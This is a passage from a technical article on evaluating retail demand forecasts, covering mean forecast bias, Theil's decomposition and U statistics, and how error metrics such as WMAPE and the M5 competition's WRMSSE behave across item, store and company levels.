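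Slow items can set off false alarms in any such signal. *Error measures* points out that they can go a long time without a sale purely by chance, which makes any forecast above zero look too high. With a forecast of 1 unit a week and a long-run MAE of 1.5, seven weeks without a sale push the tracking signal to 4.7. An item with a one-in-four chance of a sale each week has a 13% chance of selling nothing for seven weeks, so a retailer with a thousand such items would get about 130 false alarms in the first seven weeks. Tracking slow items in groups gives fewer false alarms, but opposite biases within a group can then cancel.

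### Finding the cause

A bias figure for the whole company rarely explains itself, but comparing the figure across parts of the data can narrow down the cause.

If the MFB is close to zero for fast sellers and far below zero for slow ones, the models were probably trained on absolute error or selected by it. More's tests at Amazon show the same effect on skewed sales. In five combinations of region and device type, a model trained with a close substitute for absolute error forecast too low at 6, 12 and 24 weeks ahead. In three of these combinations, training with squared error produced forecasts that were too high at every horizon, although in theory they should be unbiased. A team should therefore check the MFB even when it has chosen the right training loss.

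In all five combinations, the under-forecast also grew with the horizon. *Automobile demand forecasting* reports that two deep-learning models instead forecast too high at long horizons, while the bias of its preferred method was stable across horizons. An MFB averaged over all horizons would understate both problems, so a buyer who orders twelve weeks ahead needs the MFB for twelve weeks.

The under-forecast from training on logarithms is easy to trace because it appears only after conversion back to units. On More's training data, the average error was close to zero in logarithms and well below zero in units. Square roots had a similar effect. But the correction can be too large. For one device, it turned a 12-week under-forecast into an over-forecast nearly three times as large and raised More's WMAPE by half.

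People also introduce bias. *A Critical Look at Measuring and Calculating Forecast Bias* (2021), a practitioner's article without data, blames over-confident sales teams for over-forecasting. It also lists sandbagging, which is forecasting low to make a target easy to beat. Jain adds that companies tend to over-forecast new products. *Judgement, Bias, and Mean Square Error*, a chapter of a book on intermittent demand, warns that planners can introduce bias when they override the software, but that a badly chosen statistical forecast may already be biased.

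To distinguish the software's bias from the bias people add, a team has to save the software's forecast before anyone changes it and calculate the MFB of both versions. It should also separate upward from downward adjustments, since optimistic forecasts for some items can cancel out deliberately low ones for others. This may improve accuracy quickly. Davydenko and Goodwin cite a 2017 study in which feedback on mean bias improved forecasters' accuracy more than feedback on accuracy did.

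Stock-outs are the hardest cause to see, because they affect both the sales history and the test data. Suppose customers want 10 units a day but the shelf holds only 8. The model learns to forecast 8, the store sells 8, and the MFB is 0 although the forecast is 20% below demand. Only a record of when the product was in stock, like Dingdong's, would reveal the bias.

RELEX recommends removing stock-out periods before scoring. This works when a late delivery caused the stock-out, but it can create a bias when high demand did. Suppose demand for an item is 8 or 12 units a day with equal probability, the forecast is the correct average of 10, and the shop stocks 10 each day. The item sells out on every high-demand day. Without those days, average sales are 8 and the MFB is +25%. With them, average sales are 9 and the MFB is +11%. The true bias is zero, so removing the stock-outs makes the error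 worse in this case. A retailer whose busiest days are the ones that sell out should estimate the missing demand or, failing that, doubt a moderate over-forecast on those items before cutting their orders.

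## What does Theil's decomposition add to a plain bias figure?

Theil's bias proportion, the squared mean error divided by the MSE, measures how much of a forecast's MSE would disappear if the team corrected its bias, which MFB does not. In the example store, the zero forecast has an MFB of −9.1%, so it is too low overall. For the store total, its mean error is −4 units a week and its MSE is 24, so its bias proportion is 16 ÷ 24 = 0.67. Adding 4 units to each week's forecast would therefore remove two-thirds of the MSE. The mean forecast has a mean error of 0, so its bias proportion is also 0.

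### Several statistics with Theil's name

The Dutch econometrician Henri Theil proposed several statistics for judging forecasts, and software packages label them inconsistently. For the store total, three common ones are:

| Statistic | Formula | Zero forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias proportion | (mean error)² ÷ MSE | 0.67 | 0 |
| U1 | RMSE ÷ (RMS of forecasts + RMS of sales) | 0.06 | 0.03 |
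| U2 | RMSE ÷ naive forecast's RMSE | 1.00 | 0.58 |

RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared value.

Confusing Theil's two U statistics can make a terrible forecast look good. In an example from the manual for Estima's RATS software, the same 14 monthly forecasts have a "Theil's U" of 9.03 and a "Theil Inequality Measure" of 0.19. The first is U2, so the errors were about nine times as large as the naive forecast's. The second is U1, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible). The bias proportion is 0.97 because all 14 forecasts missed in the same direction by similar amounts. The SAS manual *Solution Mode Output* labels U1 as "U" and uses "U1" for a different ratio, the RMSE divided by the RMS of the actual values.

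U1 is a bad way to choose a forecast, because its denominator includes the forecast itself and a higher forecast can improve the score. Item B sells 1 unit a week on average. Forecasting 1 unit gives a U1 of 0.58, but forecasting 2 units gives 0.50, the lowest of any constant forecast. Forecasting 4 units, four times average sales, scores the same as forecasting 1 unit. In general, the constant forecast with the lowest U1 is the RMS of sales, which is above the mean whenever sales vary. A forecast of zero always scores 1, however close to zero the sales are.

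The Economics Network's *Forecast Evaluation using Theil’s Inequality Coefficients*, a guide for lecturers, shows the same flaw with a series that alternates between −1 and 1. One forecast is zero in nine periods out of ten, and the other is always three times the actual value. The near-zero forecast has a lower MSE (0.98 against 4) but a worse U1 (0.96 against 0.50).

### Two ways to split the MSE

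The MSE of any forecast, constant or not, is the sum of two parts:

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

For the zero forecast, the mean squared error of 24 is the sum of a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 8. The variance comes from the store's weekly ups and downs, and adding a constant to the forecast cannot reduce it.

Theil split the variance further. Since each error is the forecast minus the actual figure, the variance of the errors depends on how much forecasts vary, how much sales vary, and how closely the two move together. With s_F and s_A for the standard deviations of forecasts and sales (dividing by n) and r for their correlation,

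variance of the errors = s_F² + s_A² − 2r·s_F·s_A

The right-hand side can be rearranged in two ways:

variance split: (s_F − s_A)² + 2(1 − r)·s_F·s_A

regression split: (s_F − r·s_A)² + (1 − r²)·s_A²

Multiplying out the brackets gives the same total for both splits. Dividing each term by the MSE turns it into a proportion. The bias proportion is the same in both splits. The variance split also gives the variance proportion, which measures the difference in spread between forecasts and sales, and the covariance proportion, which measures their imperfect correlation. The regression split instead gives the regression proportion, which is the error that a straight-line adjustment of the forecasts could remove, and the disturbance proportion, which is the remaining error.

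| Store total | Zero forecast | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.67 | 0 |
| *Variance split:* variance | 0.33 | 1 |
| *Variance split:* covariance | 0 | 0 |
| *Regression split:* regression | 0 | 0 |
| *Regression split:* disturbance | 0.33 | 1 |

Both forecasts are flat, so their correlation with sales is undefined. The table uses zero because a flat forecast can't follow changes in sales.

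### Why the variance proportion misleads

Store sales were 44, 48, 40 and 44. If nobody can predict the timing of those changes, the mean forecast, a flat 44, is the best available. The variance split attributes all of its error to a lack of spread. The regression split puts the same error under disturbance, where unpredictable error belongs.

Clive Granger and Paul Newbold criticised the variance proportion in 1973. As The Economics Network summarises their case, nobody should expect an optimal forecast to have the same standard deviation as the series it predicts. According to *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting* (Clements, 2017), they objected more broadly to any comparison of the statistical properties of forecasts with those of actual figures, and wanted forecasters to study the errors instead. Their article, reprinted in Granger (2001) as *Some Comments on the Evaluation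 of Economic Forecasts*, begins by asking how good a set of forecasts is and whether the forecaster can change the procedure to get better ones. They complained that most evaluation techniques only ranked methods.

The algebra supports them. If a forecast captures everything predictable about sales, then sales equal the forecast plus a surprise that is unrelated to it. The variance of sales is then the variance of the forecast plus the variance of the surprise, so an ideal forecast always varies less than sales do. Its regression proportion is 0, but its variance proportion is

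(s_A − s_F) ÷ (s_A + s_F)

That is 0.03 when 90% of the variance in sales is predictable, 0.17 when half of it is, and 0.52 when only 10% is. An ideal forecast therefore looks worse for items that are harder to forecast.

A team that tried to lower the variance proportion could make its forecasts less accurate. Adding random noise to the mean forecast until it varied as much as store sales would reduce the variance proportion to about 0 but double the expected MSE from 8 to 16. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, make the same point with a series that is pure noise around zero. The best linear forecast of that series is zero in every period, although a chart of the forecast looks nothing like the data.

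The variance split is still in use. EViews' *Forecast Basics*, part of the manual for a widely used econometrics package, advises that a "good" forecast should have small bias and variance proportions. EViews' *Forecasting with ARMA Errors* uses a model to forecast seven years of monthly housing starts and treats the large variance proportion as a sign of poor tracking. The forecasts follow the seasonal pattern at first and then flatten out to the mean. Forecasts should flatten when a series becomes unpredictable that far ahead, and the variance proportion can't distinguish this from a failure to track a predictable pattern. Seasonal patterns usually stay predictable, so the flattening may well be a real fault here.

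A high disturbance proportion means only that the team can't improve the forecast with a straight-line adjustment. The forecast may still miss a predictable pattern. For example, a flat forecast that ignores a predictable Christmas peak has a disturbance proportion of 1 if its average is right, because no straight-line adjustment of a flat forecast can create a peak. For this reason, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, did not call a forecast optimal just because its bias and regression terms were zero.

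### Errors that a bias figure misses

The regression proportion is the main thing the decomposition adds to MFB. Suppose an item is forecast to sell 50 units in each of two ordinary weeks and 150 in each of two promotion weeks, and actually sells 50, 70, 130 and 150. The errors are 0, −20, +20 and 0, so the MFB and the bias proportion are both 0. But the forecast is 10 units too low on average in ordinary weeks and 10 too high in promotion weeks. Replacing 50 with 60 and 150 with 140 would lower the MSE from 200 to 100, so the regression proportion is 0.5.

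Theil's decomposition can reveal a systematic error that barely shows up in the average error. Mincer and Zarnowitz found this in business forecasts of US investment in plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts were only 2% too low on average, and bias made up 4% of the MSE. The regression term made up 44%, because high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low.

The proportions depend, however, on whether the data are levels or percentage changes. In the SAS example, a model simulates 142 months of unemployment rates, and the disturbance proportion is 0.95. When SAS expresses the same predictions as percentage changes from the previous month's actual rate, the disturbance proportion is 0.06 and the regression proportion is 0.85. The simulated levels follow the actual levels fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85, but the predicted monthly changes have almost no correlation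 with the actual changes. A retailer that orders by the unit should apply the decomposition to units.

### A large bias can have a small proportion

The zero forecast misses all of item B's demand, so its MFB for that item is −100%. Yet its bias proportion is only 0.25, because the mean error is −1, which squared is a quarter of the MSE of 4. Mincer and Zarnowitz report the opposite case, in which a set of forecasts of US consumer spending was just 3% too low on average, but bias made up 76% of its MSE because the forecasts had little other error.

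The two figures are linked by

bias proportion = (MFB ÷ relative RMSE)²

where the relative RMSE is the RMSE divided by mean sales. For the store total, the zero forecast has an MFB of −9.1% and a relative RMSE of 11.1%. The ratio is −0.82, and its square is 0.67. For item B, the relative RMSE is 200%, so even a bias of −100% gives only 0.25.

More test data wouldn't help. If an item sells s units with probability p and otherwise nothing, a forecast of zero has a mean error of −ps and an MSE of ps². Its bias proportion is therefore p²s² ÷ ps² = p, whatever the size of a sale. For an item that sells in one week out of twenty, the proportion is 0.05 even though the forecast misses every unit of demand, so a dashboard that flagged items with a high bias proportion would miss it.

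Squaring also removes the sign, so a proportion of 0.67 could mean too much stock or too little. Because the MSE is sensitive to outliers, a single extreme week can lower the proportion even as the bias grows. If the store had sold 148 units in week 2 instead of 48, the zero forecast's mean error would go from −4 to −29, but its bias proportion would fall from 0.67 to 0.29.

### How much bias comes from chance

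Even an unbiased forecast rarely has a mean error of exactly zero. If its errors are independent with variance σ², the expected squared mean error over n periods is σ²/n and the expected MSE is σ², so the bias proportion is typically about 1/n. Over four weeks that is 0.25, the same as the zero forecast's figure for item B.

The bias proportion is also a t-test in another form. To test whether the mean error differs from zero, statisticians divide it by its standard error, which they estimate from the spread of the errors. With U for the bias proportion, the square of the result is

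t² = (n − 1)U ÷ (1 − U)

For the store total this is 3 × 0.67 ÷ 0.33 = 6, so t is −2.45. An unbiased forecast with independent, normally distributed errors would get a value at least this far from zero about 9% of the time. For item B, t² is 1, which such a forecast would match or exceed about 39% of the time. The formula also gives the proportion needed for significance at the usual 5% level:

| Test periods | Typical proportion from chance alone | Proportion needed for significance |
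|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| 26 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 52 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 104 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Short records leave a lot of room for argument. One set of forecasts for US industrial production in Mincer and Zarnowitz had 24% of its MSE in bias over 11 years. They report a t-value of 1.87 and mark it as significant at the 10% level. The formula gives 1.79, just short of the 1.81 required. (Their published values fit a version with n in place of n − 1.)

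Correlated errors are a more serious problem than small samples. The SAS simulation has a bias proportion of only 0.04, but with 142 months the formula gives t = 2.4, which looks significant. However, the model feeds its own predictions back in each month, so it will tend to miss in the same direction for long stretches. If the correlation between successive errors were just 0.5, halving with each further month, an unbiased forecast's typical proportion would be about 3/n instead of 1/n, and the adjusted t-value would be 1.4.

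Retail forecasts have this problem whenever they extend more than one period ahead. If demand shifts unexpectedly this week, every forecast already made for the coming weeks misses the shift. Diebold and Lopez note that even the best possible forecasts have correlated errors at longer horizons. Their simplest remedy for forecasts k periods ahead is to test only every k-th error. A buyer who makes a twelve-week-ahead forecast every week for a year would then have four or five usable errors out of 52, far too few to detect a modest bias.

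### Theil's correction

Theil also proposed a way to remove the bias and regression terms from future forecasts. The analyst takes past forecasts and sales and fits the line

actual = a + b × forecast

by least squares, then puts each new forecast into the formula. A forecast with neither kind of error has a = 0 and b = 1, and the line leaves it unchanged. For the promotion example, a = 20 and b = 0.8, which turns 50 into 60 and 150 into 140. For the plant and equipment forecasts, in billions of dollars, the line was 13.3 + 0.605 × forecast, so a forecast of 40 would become 37.5 and one of 25 would become 28.4.

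The bias and regression proportions add up to the share of past MSE that the fitted line would have removed, which was 48% for plant and equipment. Part of that reduction wouldn't carry over to new data, because a line fitted to ten errors would remove about 20% of the MSE even from a forecast that needed no correction. Ahlburg (1984), in *Forecast evaluation and improvement using theil's decomposition*, applied the method to price expectations and housing starts, and claimed only that it "may improve forecast accuracy".

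Clements gives an example that separates hindsight from real gains. It covers 16 years of forecasts for an output index of the gas, electricity and water industries. Each year's correction uses the average of earlier errors only, so a forecaster could have made it at the time. The bias proportions below follow from the published errors:

| Forecast | Bias proportion | Actual reduction in squared error |
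|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend (too low on average) | 27% | 20% |
| Exponential trend (too high on average) | 23% | 9% |

The correction improved both forecasts, but by less than the proportion suggests. It adapted slowly, as Clements notes, and in some years it increased the error. The exponential trend had mostly been too high during the 1950s, so the correction lowered it. Growth then picked up, and the uncorrected trend was too low by 1.8 points in 1962 and 2.8 in 1963. The correction increased those errors to 3.5 and 4.3 points.

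Theil's method assumes past biases will continue. Davydenko and Goodwin cite a 1997 study by Goodwin in which giving recent observations more weight in the regression improved the corrections when biases were changing. That should help after a gradual shift, but weighting can't correct in advance for a new competitor or the end of a promotion. A retailer should also refit the line after it replaces its forecasting model, because the old model's errors are a poor guide to the new one's.

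A line also can't be fitted to forecasts that don't vary, so the team can correct only the average for the example store. Adding 4 units a week to the zero forecast corrects the store total but doesn't show which items need them. If the team instead corrects each item by its own mean error, item A stays at 40 and each slow item goes from 0 to 1, which is the same as the mean forecast.

### When to use the proportion, and when MFB is enough

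The bias proportion helps a team decide whether to correct a forecast, which can be worthwhile even if the bias isn't significant at the 5% level. A correction based on n past errors adds an estimation error with variance σ²/n, so it reduces expected squared error if the true squared bias is larger than that. When the two are equal, the proportion would typically be about 2 ÷ (n + 1), which corresponds to t² = 2. With 52 weeks of independent errors, a team could consider correcting any forecast with a bias proportion above about 0.04.

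By this rule, the store total qualifies with a t² of 6, but a single slow item, with a t² of 1, doesn't. The four slow items together have 16 errors with the same proportion of 0.25. If we treat those errors as independent, t² is 15 × 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 5, so a correction for the group looks worthwhile. Teams with thousands of slow items will usually have to pool them, because no single item has enough sales to justify its own correction.

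For routine monitoring, MFB is the better figure. It has a sign, and a planner can convert it directly into units to order. It also doesn't shrink just because an item is hard to forecast, whereas the bias proportion does and can be small even for a forecast of zero. A team that finds a large MFB can calculate the bias proportion and t² to see whether a constant correction is likely to help. If the MFB is close to zero but the errors are still large, the regression proportion is worth checking, particularly for items with promotions.

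## How do scores change between item, store and company level?

At item level in the example store, the zero forecast has a lower WMAPE (13.6%) than the mean forecast (18.2%). At store level, the mean forecast has the lower WMAPE, at 4.5% against 9.1%. The forecasts are the same, but the store-level calculation adds up the items' forecasts and demand before measuring the error, so errors in opposite directions cancel.

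### Two rules for coherent forecasts

WMAPE cannot rise when a team adds series together. Suppose a store's items have errors e₁ to eₖ in some week. Forecasts and sales both add up, so the store's error that week is the sum of the item errors, and the size of a sum is never larger than the sum of the sizes:

|e₁ + … + eₖ| ≤ |e₁| + … + |eₖ|

The left side is the store's absolute error for the week, and the right side is the sum of the items' absolute errors. Both WMAPEs divide the total error across all weeks by the same total sales, so the store's WMAPE can't be higher than the items'. The two sides are equal only if no item's forecast was too high while another's was too low. In week 1, the mean forecast was 3 units too low for item B and 1 unit too high for each of items C, D and E. That counts as 6 units of error for the items and none for the store. The zero forecast's errors cancel only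 in week 3, when it was 4 units too high for item A and 4 units too low for item D.

Pooled MFB, by contrast, is the same at every level because its numerator is the sum of all signed errors, and grouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the result. The zero forecast has an MFB of −9.1% whether the team calculates it from items or from store totals.

The two rules combine into a chain:

size of MFB ≤ company WMAPE ≤ store WMAPE ≤ item WMAPE

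At store level, the zero forecast's WMAPE of 9.1% is already as low as its bias allows.

Both rules also apply when the team adds up weeks instead of items. The table includes the topped-up forecast, which gives item A 44 units a week and the slow items none:

| Forecast | WMAPE: item, weekly | WMAPE: store, weekly | WMAPE: item, four weeks | WMAPE: store, four weeks | MFB at every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
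| Mean | 18.2% | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Zero | 13.6% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | −9.1% |
| Topped-up | 18.2% | 4.5% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |

The mean and topped-up forecasts have the same weekly scores at both levels. They differ only in the column for items over four weeks, which is the weighted absolute bias.

The rules apply only when forecasts are coherent and scores are pooled. If a company forecasts each level separately, its company-level forecast can be worse than the sum of its item forecasts. When a dashboard shows a different mean forecast bias at each level, the forecasts don't add up, someone has averaged percentages instead of pooling them, or some items are missing from one of the levels.

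### Random errors cancel, shared bias doesn't

Suppose every item in a range sells 10 units a week on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and items vary independently. Every forecast is 9.5, half a unit below the mean. For n items, the total bias is 0.5n units, but the standard deviation of total sales is only 5√n, because chance highs and lows partly offset each other.

| Items added up | Average sales | Bias | Random error (standard deviation) | RMSE ÷ sales | Theil's bias proportion | RMSSE |
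|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 50% | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 7.1% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0.99 | 7.11 |

For a single item, the bias makes up only 1% of the MSE, and the RMSSE is 0.71, the same as for a perfect forecast of steady demand. For 10,000 items combined, the bias is nearly the whole error. As more items are added together, the percentage error falls towards the 5% bias but not below it.

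RMSSE, by contrast, rises as the team combines more items. The naive forecast's errors are random too, so they also cancel, and the RMSSE is √(½ + n × 0.005). Percentage errors can therefore fall while scaled errors rise at higher levels of the same hierarchy. An unbiased forecast would have an RMSSE of 0.71 at every level in this example.

Real items don't vary independently, because hot weather or a holiday changes demand for many of them at once. A forecast that misses the holiday is wrong for all of those items. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the items' errors would raise the random error in the total for 10,000 items from 500 units to about 5,000, as much as the bias. A large error in a company total therefore doesn't prove that the forecast is biased. Unlike the error from a missed holiday, bias persists from week to week.

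The same thing happens when daily figures are averaged into weeks. *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding* (Salatiello, Birr and Kunz, 2025), a paper from the fashion retailer Zalando, scored forecasts of the M5 item-store series by day and by weekly average. The model that did best on both measures had an RMSE of 2.09 units for single days and 1.18 for weekly averages. If its daily errors had been independent, the weekly RMSE would have been 0.79. Forecasts that were too high or too low over a whole week accounted for about 32% of the daily mean squared error, compared with 14% for independent errors. Many errors therefore last for several days, and a weekly score makes them easier to see.

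### WRMSSE step by step

The M5 organisers wanted one number for all 12 levels of their hierarchy, so they combined RMSSE scores into the weighted RMSSE, or WRMSSE. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the 30,490 item-store forecasts to get forecasts for all 42,840 series.
2. Calculate the RMSSE of each series.
3. Within each level, weight each series by its share of dollar sales over the last 28 days of training data, and add up the weighted scores.
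4. Average the 12 level scores, each counting for one-twelfth.

Makridakis and colleagues write the last two steps as a single weighted sum over all series. Each level has the same total weight because every level contains the same sales, grouped differently.

The M5 document states that the weights use units multiplied by price, but later papers often describe them as sales volume. Salatiello and colleagues, for example, write that the weights are proportional to total sales volume, though they link to public code for the metric, so their published scores may still use dollar sales. Weighting by revenue instead of volume gives more weight to slow-selling, expensive items.

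The example store has two levels, and each counts for half. For simplicity, the weights here use revenue in the test weeks. Item A brings in 320 of the 640 total, so its weight is 0.5. Each slow item has a weight of 0.125. The store total is the only series on its level, so its weight is 1. Its sales changed by 4 units every week in training, which gives a naive MSE of 16.

| | Mean forecast | Zero forecast |
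|---|---|---|
| Item A: RMSSE (weight 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Each slow item: RMSSE (weight 0.125) | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Item level | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Store level: RMSSE | √(8 ÷ 16) = 0.71 | √(24 ÷ 16) = 1.22 |
| WRMSSE | **0.68** | **0.97** |

Taking the weights from the last four training weeks, as in M5, gives the same two scores after rounding. Most of the gap between them comes from the store level, where the zero forecast's bias has accumulated. The topped-up forecast scores 0.84. It matches the mean forecast at store level but does much worse on item A.

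### What the M5 ranking rewarded

The WRMSSE weights the 12 M5 levels equally, so a small number of series get most of the weight. The nine levels above single products contain 154 series in total and get 75% of the weight, while the 30,490 item-store series get 8%.

Teams' scores also differed far more at the upper levels. Among the top 50, scores for the company total ranged from 0.162 to 0.359, while item-store scores ranged only from 0.875 to 0.912. The company total therefore had about five times as much influence on the ranking as the item-store level, although each counts for one-twelfth of the overall score. Because the total is a single series over 28 days, luck must have played some part.

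| Team (final rank) | Company total | Stores | Items, whole company | Items by store | WRMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YJ_STU (1) | 0.199 | 0.400 | 0.966 | 0.884 | 0.520 |
| Matthias (2) | 0.186 | 0.416 | 1.023 | 0.907 | 0.528 |
| wyzJack_STU (6) | 0.248 | 0.431 | 0.953 | 0.875 | 0.544 |
| Daniela A (28) | 0.162 | 0.483 | 0.988 | 0.892 | 0.561 |

No team had the best scores at every level. The runner-up had the best scores of the top 50 for states, categories and departments, but close to the worst for items. This is because it trained models on item-store sales and then scaled the forecasts with multipliers, guided by a separate neural network's forecasts for the top five levels. The fifth-placed team also rescaled its forecasts, so that each department in each store kept its average of the previous 28 days. Two of the five prize-winners therefore adjusted their totals directly, a sensible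 way to lower a score that depends so heavily on totals.

The top 50 teams beat the organisers' best benchmark by an average of 40% on the company total but by only about 3% on the three product levels. When Makridakis and colleagues ranked the teams on every series without weights, the teams that had finished 8th, 10th and 11th ranked highest, and only one of the five winners did about as well. They conclude that the winners had concentrated on expensive and fast-moving products.

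The table also confirms that scaled errors can rise as series are added together. The winner's score rises from 0.884 for items by store to 0.929 for items by state and 0.966 for items across the company, and all the other top-50 teams show the same pattern. Because the forecasts are coherent, their pooled WMAPE can't have risen. The scaled errors probably rise because an item's forecasts miss in the same direction in many stores, while the day-to-day noise in the naive forecast's errors partly cancels out. At higher levels, the scores drop to around 0.2, probably because total sales follow a strong weekly pattern that a good model captures but a naive forecast based on the previous day misses.

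Salatiello and colleagues found another conflict between levels when they trained the same network twice, once with a loss designed for count data and once with squared error. The count-data loss gave lower daily and weekly RMSE on item-store series, but squared error gave a lower WRMSSE (0.620 against 0.634). They suggest this is because squared error makes a model fit the large, variable series better.

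### Five models and two opposite rankings

Sprangers, Mergenthaler Canseco and colleagues (2026), in *The Nixtlaverse*, tested five models on all 30,490 M5 item-store series, and their results show how far item scores and hierarchy scores can diverge. They work at Nixtla, a forecasting software company whose libraries supplied four of the models. The team refitted the models at each of three start dates and forecast 28 days ahead. MASE and RMSE are simple averages over all series and start dates. The other two columns cover only the last start date.

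| Model | MASE | RMSE | WRMSSE | Total forecast ÷ total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHITS (neural network) | **0.874** | 1.421 | 1.888 | 0.70 |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | 1.050 | **1.382** | **0.673** | 0.99 |
| Croston | 1.073 | 1.412 | 0.957 | 1.03 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.196 | 1.781 | 0.847 | 0.99 |
| LightGBM | 1.568 | 1.534 | 1.045 | 1.06 |

NHITS has the best MASE by a wide margin, but its WRMSSE is the worst by an even wider margin. Its forecasts add up to 70% of actual sales, and to between 66% and 70% across the three start dates. A team that used MASE to choose its model would therefore order about a third too little stock.

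The RMSE column is more worrying because RMSE squares errors and so should favour forecasts of the mean, yet NHITS is only 3% behind AutoETS. As in the first row of the bias table, random error outweighs even a large bias for single items. Changing from MASE to RMSE would have picked the right model here, but the margin is too small to indicate a 30% shortfall, which the MFB shows immediately at any level.

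Croston and the seasonal naive forecast also change order. Croston is better on both item-level metrics but worse on WRMSSE, even though its total is only 3% too high. Its forecasts are flat, so they miss the weekly cycle, which is hard to see in one item's sales but obvious in a store's.

The NHITS result is stable. Three more training runs with different random seeds changed its MASE by at most 0.002, and its WRMSSE stayed between 1.73 and 1.89. Between 12% and 17% of its forecasts were negative, but setting these to zero lowered the WRMSSE only from 1.888 to 1.885.

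Sprangers and colleagues caution that they tuned none of the models and gave the neural network a fixed training budget, so the table doesn't rank the methods. LightGBM, for example, scores 1.045 here, while the M5 winner scored 0.520 with a tuned combination of LightGBM models. They also caution that the cause of NHITS's shortfall is unconfirmed. NHITS trained on its default loss, mean absolute error, which is minimized by forecasting the median, and for most of these series the median is at or near zero. That fits the shortfall, but proving it would require training the network again with a different loss. I would expect that to close most of the gap, since the theory predicts this error, though the 1,000-step training budget may account for some of it.

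NHITS ranks first on MASE, which is also the easiest metric to compute. MASE took one call to the paper's software, while WRMSSE needed a separate procedure with the full product hierarchy.

### Averages that hide a whole level

Items in single stores make up 71% of the 42,840 series, so a simple average over all series is not a neutral alternative to WRMSSE. Sprangers and colleagues' second M5 test shows the effect. They forecast every series at every level separately, then adjusted the forecasts in two ways so that they added up across levels. Before adjustment, LightGBM's forecasts failed to add up by as much as 18,071 units.

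| LightGBM forecasts | MASE, average of all series | MASE, departments | MASE, company total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1.476 | 1.149 | 2.163 |
| Bottom-up | 1.653 | 5.694 | 1.723 |
| Optimal reconciliation | 1.321 | better than separate | 0.605 |

Adding up the item forecasts made the department forecasts five times worse. But there are only seven departments, so this adds less than 0.001 to the average over all series. A category manager's forecast could be useless without noticeably changing that average. For AutoETS, whose forecasts were nearly unbiased, neither method changed the scores much.

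### Which levels should count?

The M5 organisers gave every level the same weight because the competition's forecasts weren't meant to support any particular decision. That reason doesn't apply to a retailer, which uses its forecasts to make specific decisions.

Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes treat the hierarchy as a problem with several objectives, since different people use different levels. In an earlier paper from 2020, quoted in *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020), they see "limited benefit" in reporting average accuracy over all levels, because a real decision rarely depends on such an average. They want the evaluation tied to what the forecasts are for. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* applies this idea to its own quarterly, half-yearly and yearly data. The half-yearly forecasts help to improve the others, but few people would act on them, so an evaluation could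 reasonably leave them out.

I think a level can be useful for making forecasts without belonging in the score. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) gives more weight within the model to the levels that matter most to decisions. It also argues that forecasts which nearly add up across levels may be good enough. In *Automobile demand forecasting*, a reconciliation method that gave priority to single car types in each market improved accuracy at that level and made it only modestly worse at higher levels.

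The M5 ranking depends on which levels the score includes. A retailer that only restocks shelves and regional warehouses might average just two levels, items by store and items by state. Among the top 50 teams, the M5 winner would then drop to 11th and the runner-up to 48th, although their scores would be only about 1% and 4% worse than the new leader's.

Kolassa's reply to Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, calls their arguments mostly correct but notes that many apply to any collection of series, hierarchical or not. The disagreement is over absolute errors, which Kolassa rejects for coherent forecasts because medians usually don't add up. An example with two items that have the same skewed demand, averaging 2 units each, shows the size of the problem:

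| Metric | Best forecast per item | Sum of the two | Best forecast of the total: independent | Positively correlated | Negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| MAE | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| MAPE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

Squared error is the only one of these metrics for which the best item forecasts add up to the best forecast of the total. For the others, the best total also depends on how the items' sales move together, so a planner can't get it by applying a standard correction to the sum of the item forecasts. A team that minimises MAE for each of the two items and adds the results gets 3.36, which is 16% below average total sales and also too low to minimise the MAE of the total.

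Kolassa allows that a company wanting the lowest MAE at each level can give up coherence, the requirement that forecasts add up across levels. But few retailers would accept store and warehouse plans that contradict each other.

### Revenue or units?

Revenue weights give more influence to items that bring in more money, where errors usually matter more. Makridakis and colleagues chose them to find methods that help a retailer with its most valuable series. In the example store, they also separate the two forecasts more clearly than volume weights do. With revenue weights, the item-level scores are 0.66 for the mean forecast and 0.71 for the zero forecast. With volume weights, they are almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.71, because item A takes 91% of the weight and its forecast is the same in both cases.

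One argument against weighting by revenue is that many decisions are about physical units, such as a car maker's production plan or a warehouse manager's use of a fixed number of pallet spaces. Another is that a high-priced item can bring in a lot of revenue but very little profit.

The M5 version also has problems. Its weights come from sales in the 28 days before the test, so a December test weights Christmas goods by their November sales. An item that sold nothing in those 28 days, perhaps because it was out of stock, has a weight of zero, so its own forecast doesn't affect the item-store score, however bad it is. The weights also multiply a ratio, RMSSE, so the result is not an amount of money. They have no effect on the score for the company total, because it is the only series at its level. The top teams differed most at that level, and the total still counts a cheap unit and an expensive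 one equally.

A retailer that cares about revenue can convert forecasts and sales into money before adding them up. This changes the picture of the example store far more than weighting does:

| | Mean forecast, units | Mean forecast, revenue | Zero forecast, units | Zero forecast, revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item WMAPE | 18.2% | 77.5% | 13.6% | 52.5% |
| Store WMAPE | 4.5% | 2.5% | 9.1% | 50% |
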